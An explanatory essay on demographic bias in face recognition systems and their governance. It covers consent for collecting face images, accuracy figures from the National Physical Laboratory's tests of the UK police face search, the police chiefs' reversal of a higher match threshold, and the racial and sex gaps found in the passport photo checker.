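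Clinicians who take over from the software may disagree as well. Lumaka and colleagues asked five African and five European clinicians to look at photographs of 127 young patients in Kinshasa and judge whether their faces showed signs of a syndrome. The African clinicians chose "clearly" in 290 of 635 judgments, and the Europeans in 222. Agreement between the two groups was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison can't show which group was right, but it shows that the judgments depended on who made them. A fallback to clinicians therefore needs testing by group, just as the software does.

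Finally, an operator can limit the system to uses the evidence supports. Clinicians could use Face2Gene to help choose a genetic test for a school-age child but not rely on it for newborns. According to the pain review, many people in pain show nothing on their faces, so a care home might send a nurse when the system raises an alert but never skip a routine check because it detects no pain. This kind of limit has few drawbacks. Excluding a whole group is harder to justify, since its members lose whatever benefit the system offers, and staff have to decide who belongs to the group. Busy staff also tend to apply the exclusion less strictly once they get used to the software, so the operator needs to check from time to time how people use it.

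### Asking people for their faces

Most of these corrections need photographs of people from groups that have often had good reason to distrust those who collect such photographs. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, set out three conditions for valid consent: people must have enough information, understand it, and agree without pressure.

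Pictures from the web usually meet none of these. Photographers sometimes publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others copy the picture but does not show that the person pictured agreed to anything. The dataset of Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN let people opt out. Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow, because people who never agreed to take part may not know that they are in the dataset.

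Pressure is harder to detect when collectors seek out poor or marginalised people. Andrews and colleagues note that attempts to reduce racial bias have included asking homeless people of colour for images of their faces. A small payment exploits someone who has few other choices, while a large one may persuade them to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. No rate of pay completely solves both problems. Collectors can reduce the pressure by recruiting from a whole group instead of its poorest members, paying everyone the same, and letting people keep the money if they later withdraw.

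Dementia raises a different problem, because many of the people whose data developers most need can't give informed consent. A relative or guardian can agree for them. Andrews and colleagues would also ask the person, in terms they can follow, and would not collect the data if the person seemed unwilling, even if the guardian agreed. According to Taati and colleagues, ethics boards often forbid researchers to reuse such videos, so a new project may have to film frail people again. The rule protects privacy, but it puts more residents through an uncomfortable examination. Asking at the start for permission to reuse the recordings for closely related research would be a reasonable compromise.

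People who agree to one use of their face images have not agreed to every use. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Its participants had agreed to take part, but such a model could help the Chinese authorities watch Uyghurs. Collectors should therefore write down the purpose and permitted uses before they take any pictures, and bind later users to them. A board of participants could decide on requests for new uses.

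People also need a simple way to withdraw. Deleting a photograph from the dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Collectors should tell people this beforehand and say when they will next retrain the model without the deleted photographs.

All of this is expensive, especially for a small company or a university group. Andrews and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia to share the cost of running consent systems. Sharing would also mean fewer requests to the same small communities, but storing more face images in one place means a single theft could expose more people.

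Some groups will still refuse to provide their data. The operator will then have no evidence that the system works for them, and their refusal does not entitle the operator to run it on them untested. The operator can offer them an equally good alternative, such as a staffed desk, or not use the system at all.

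## Two British systems used with a known bias

British authorities decided to use two face systems even though they had measured a harmful gap between demographic groups in each. A mistake by the face search in the Police National Database can draw an innocent person into a criminal investigation, while a mistake by the online passport photo checker mostly wastes people's time and annoys them.

### The police search and its test

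The Police National Database lets UK police forces share intelligence. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can compare it with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. Forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec, which the Home Office has also chosen to supply its age estimator. Many people in the photographs have no conviction, and Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that police never charged large numbers of them.

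The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched a database of about 180,000 photographs, almost all of them real custody pictures, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. The database also held a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any result was therefore wrong.

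With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person isn't there. These are the results at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
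| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who are not in the database would produce about 0.4 false results per 1,000 searches for white people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. Among Black people, the rate would be 99 per 1,000 for women and 4 per 1,000 for men. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

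Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that at certain settings the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the test included only 82 white women, with about ten searches each, so their rate of 0.1% seems to come from a single false positive. The rate for Black women is more reliable, although with 60 volunteers its 95% interval still runs from about 5% to 15%. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7 it falls to about five, because the rate for white women rises to 14.9%, but both groups have far higher false positive rates than at 0.8.

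The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use, so it is unclear which row of the table describes real police searches. The Home Office does say that at the police setting the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below, so the figures for 0.8 may be the best case. At 0.75, the software would return 385 false results per 1,000 searches for Black women.

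Real searches also differ from the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while CCTV stills often aren't, and the laboratory warns that a change in image quality may call for a different threshold. The real database is about 100 times as large, which gives each search many more chances of a false match. The test therefore shows that the software has a gap, but it can't be used to predict how many wrong results police get.

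### Who can come under suspicion

A false match directly affects somebody in the custody photographs who looks like the person in the CCTV picture, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group. The person in the CCTV picture remains unidentified. The laboratory gives the example of police identifying the person in the custody photograph as a potential suspect. They might then question or even arrest someone unconnected with the crime. A false match by a different system, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist. He says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

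The laboratory also estimated whose photographs would come up wrongly if police searches had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates, although they made up only about 1% of arrests across the six groups. White men would be 29%, although they made up 69% of arrests. These estimates assume the evenly balanced test database, and the real database probably has a different mix.

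Police choices about whom to search for also affect the results, and a force that monitors only its software would miss this effect. If officers searched for all six groups equally often, the share of wrong top candidates who were Black women would rise from 9% to 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searched pictures can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

### From first warning to publication

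The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's test. According to Wilding and Boffey, it updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its own tests the following year found more false positives for women than for men and performance that varied across racial groups. The update also returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version.

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the Home Office agreed contracts for independent testing in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold for a potential match, and recorded that this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed the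 change a month after making it.

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs learned of the problem.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Lord Hanson later said that the Home Office had briefed the ICO ahead of publication. Both accounts can be true, but a few days' notice gave the ICO no chance to influence the decision about the threshold.

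Several elected police and crime commissioners also objected. In a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), they said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards and that the absence of any known harm was a matter of luck.

### The case for carrying on

The police had serious reasons for wanting the lower threshold. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without face search and typically minutes with it. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on CCTV images and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court later jailed him for life. A search that returns nothing may leave a dangerous person free for longer, and many victims of crime belong to the groups the software serves badly.

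The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator compares each candidate with the original picture, and an investigating officer then checks any match the operator confirms. Police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for other support before they act. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these checks. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

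Human review reduces the harm but doesn't by itself remove the gap between groups. If reviewers wrongly accepted one false result in 50, then at a threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would still produce about two wrong suspects, while 1,000 such searches for white people would produce 0.008. Review would cut both numbers by 98% and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio would shrink only if reviewers were better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups that the software most often gets wrong. The laboratory did not test the reviewers, so its results can't support the claim that reviewers protect people from the bias.

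The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, to examine how forces use the technology, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The recorded rate was 56% before the police raised the threshold in 2024, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same systems.

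The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

This damages the Home Office's defence, which depended on officers making those checks every time. The gaps in the records also make it less reassuring that forces had reported no wrongful arrests, since a force can't trace an arrest to a search it didn't log. The ICO's audits support these concerns. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that compliance was lower for searches of stored images than for live recognition.

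### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and almost the same database, and the results were much better (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Idemia scores similarity on a different scale. Correct matches scored at least 3,981 and wrong candidates at most 3,051, so the software made no errors for any group at any threshold between these values.

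Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. With so few volunteers, the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant, though a difference by age was. At a very high threshold of 7,727, the software found 90.2% of the Black women in the database and 95.3% of the Black men, a significant difference.

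The Home Office announced in November 2026 that its new algorithm had no bias, presumably on the strength of this test. The result is very good, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is unbiased. If the software were prone to false matches for 5% of Black women, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 searches would probably have escaped the test too, but it would grow to about 1 in 100 against the larger database of 19 million photographs if the software compares each entry independently. The test pictures were also clearer than many that police will submit.

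Forces were not yet using the new algorithm in November 2026. In December 2025 the Home Office had planned operational tests for early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the system to go live that year. The Home Office later announced that forces could roll it out from 2027.

The choice of threshold could undo the improvement. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and the Home Office expects the police to monitor the system in use. But the police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The police chiefs made this kind of change in 2024, when they went back to a threshold they knew to be biased. The Home Office should set a minimum threshold that police can't lower without a new test by demographic group, and should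 publish any change.

### What the police could have done instead

The test worked, but it came late, after police had used the search for a decade. Disclosure failed, because the public and the regulator learned of the bias more than a year after the police did. Inspectors found that supervision of officers and their records failed too. The most serious failure was in correction, because the police chiefs withdrew a measure that greatly reduced the bias.

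Investigators would have lost many leads if the higher threshold had been kept. The share of searches that returned anything fell from 56% to 14%, a loss of 42 in every 100 searches, or about 10,500 a month at the usual volume. These figures don't show how many useful leads were lost. Some of the lost results were false, and the change was meant to remove those, but others would have been correct matches from poor pictures. On the laboratory's clear photographs, the system found 91.9% of the people in the database even at the strictest threshold, so forces may have lost mostly false results, or their own pictures may have been much worse than the laboratory's.

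The police could have taken past cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, rerun the searches at both thresholds, and counted how many correct matches the higher one lost. They could also have tested thresholds in between. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost 16 correct matches in every 1,000 and cut false results for Black women from 99 in 1,000 to 12.

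A higher threshold also affects groups unequally. At 0.9, the software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of the Black men. A missed match does not put an innocent person under suspicion, so this gap is less harmful to the people in the photographs. But it could mean that police solve fewer crimes committed by Black suspects or against Black men, and they should monitor it.

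Missed matches mostly harm victims, and pausing the search altogether would have harmed them more. Police would have lost all the correct matches as well as the false ones, and many identifications would again have taken days or weeks. Police can still pause a system in practice. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. For the national database, a partial pause would have been more reasonable than a complete one. Police could have kept the higher threshold for ordinary cases and allowed a lower one for murders, rapes or missing children, with a second reviewer and a written reason each time.

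Replacing the software was the best long-term option, but too slow to be the only one. If forces start using the new algorithm in January 2027, they will have run well over 600,000 searches since police chiefs learned of the bias. Upgrading the existing software might have been quicker. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database used version 5.5 when Cognitec was already selling version 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. That claim needed independent testing, which the laboratory could have done by running the newer version on the same photographs.

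Given what the police knew in 2024, they should have kept the higher threshold until they had a better algorithm, with exceptions for the most serious cases. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender biases. The police never collected the evidence needed to answer that question, and without it they had no good reason to return to the lower threshold.

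### The passport photo checker

People who renew a British passport online can upload a photograph. Software checks it at once for faults such as closed eyes, an open mouth or a poor background. If the software wrongly rejects a photograph, the applicant can take another or submit the same one with a note explaining why it is acceptable.

The Home Office launched the checker in 2016. Its research with users from a wide range of ethnic groups had found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photograph, but it went ahead because it judged the checker's overall performance good enough. Adam Vaughan reported this in New Scientist's *UK launched passport photo checker it knew would fail with dark skin* (2019), using documents released under freedom of information law.

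But only a minority of British applicants have very dark or very light skin, so the overall figure could be good even if the system still often failed for these groups, which had struggled before. The Home Office needed to measure the rejection rate for each group and set a limit on it.

The BBC measured the gap in 2020. For *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women*, Maryam Ahmed ran photographs of more than 1,000 politicians from around the world through the checker. These are the shares that it graded as poor quality:

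| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

Women with the darkest skin were four times as likely to get a poor grade as women with the lightest. Politicians' portraits are usually better lit than photos people take at home, so the rates for real applicants could differ.

The rates per photograph also understate the difficulty some people face. If each attempt were independent, a darker-skinned woman would have about a 5% chance of failing twice in a row (0.22 × 0.22), but the cause of the first failure is often still present in the next attempt. Elaine Owusu, a Black student, told the BBC that she uploaded five different photographs and the checker wrongly flagged her mouth as open in each one. She eventually got a photograph accepted by adding a note, but she objected to having to override a system that was not built for her.

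The Home Office replied that more than nine million people had used the service, that its systems were improving and that it would continue to develop and evaluate them. The BBC's figures are six years old and may not apply to the current version. A new test by skin tone and sex would show whether the gap has closed.

In this case early research found the problem before launch, and the failures came afterwards, in correction and disclosure. The harm is much smaller than in a police search, and applicants can override the checker, so there was a case for launching it with a known gap, provided that people were told about the gap. A notice on the page that the checker more often wrongly rejects people with very dark or very light skin, next to a clear button to submit the photograph anyway, would have taken almost no effort to add and would have spared applicants from thinking that they had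 done something wrong.

Making the checker less strict, for example by accepting photographs when it could not determine with confidence whether the mouth was open, would have been the equivalent of changing the match threshold. More unsuitable photographs would then have reached passport staff, and some applicants would have had to send a new one later, delaying their passports. Pausing the checker would have left staff to catch every unsuitable photograph and taken instant feedback away from everyone, including the large majority for whom it worked. That seems disproportionate for an error that an applicant can override.

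Retraining or replacing the software would have cost more at the start, but the Home Office was well placed to do it. Whenever an applicant overrides a rejection and a member of staff accepts the picture, the department learns that the checker made a mistake. With applicants' permission, it could collect those photographs, use some to retrain the software and keep others, showing different people, to test it. The test would also need photographs from other sources, because the overrides leave out everyone who gave up and paid for a photograph in a shop.
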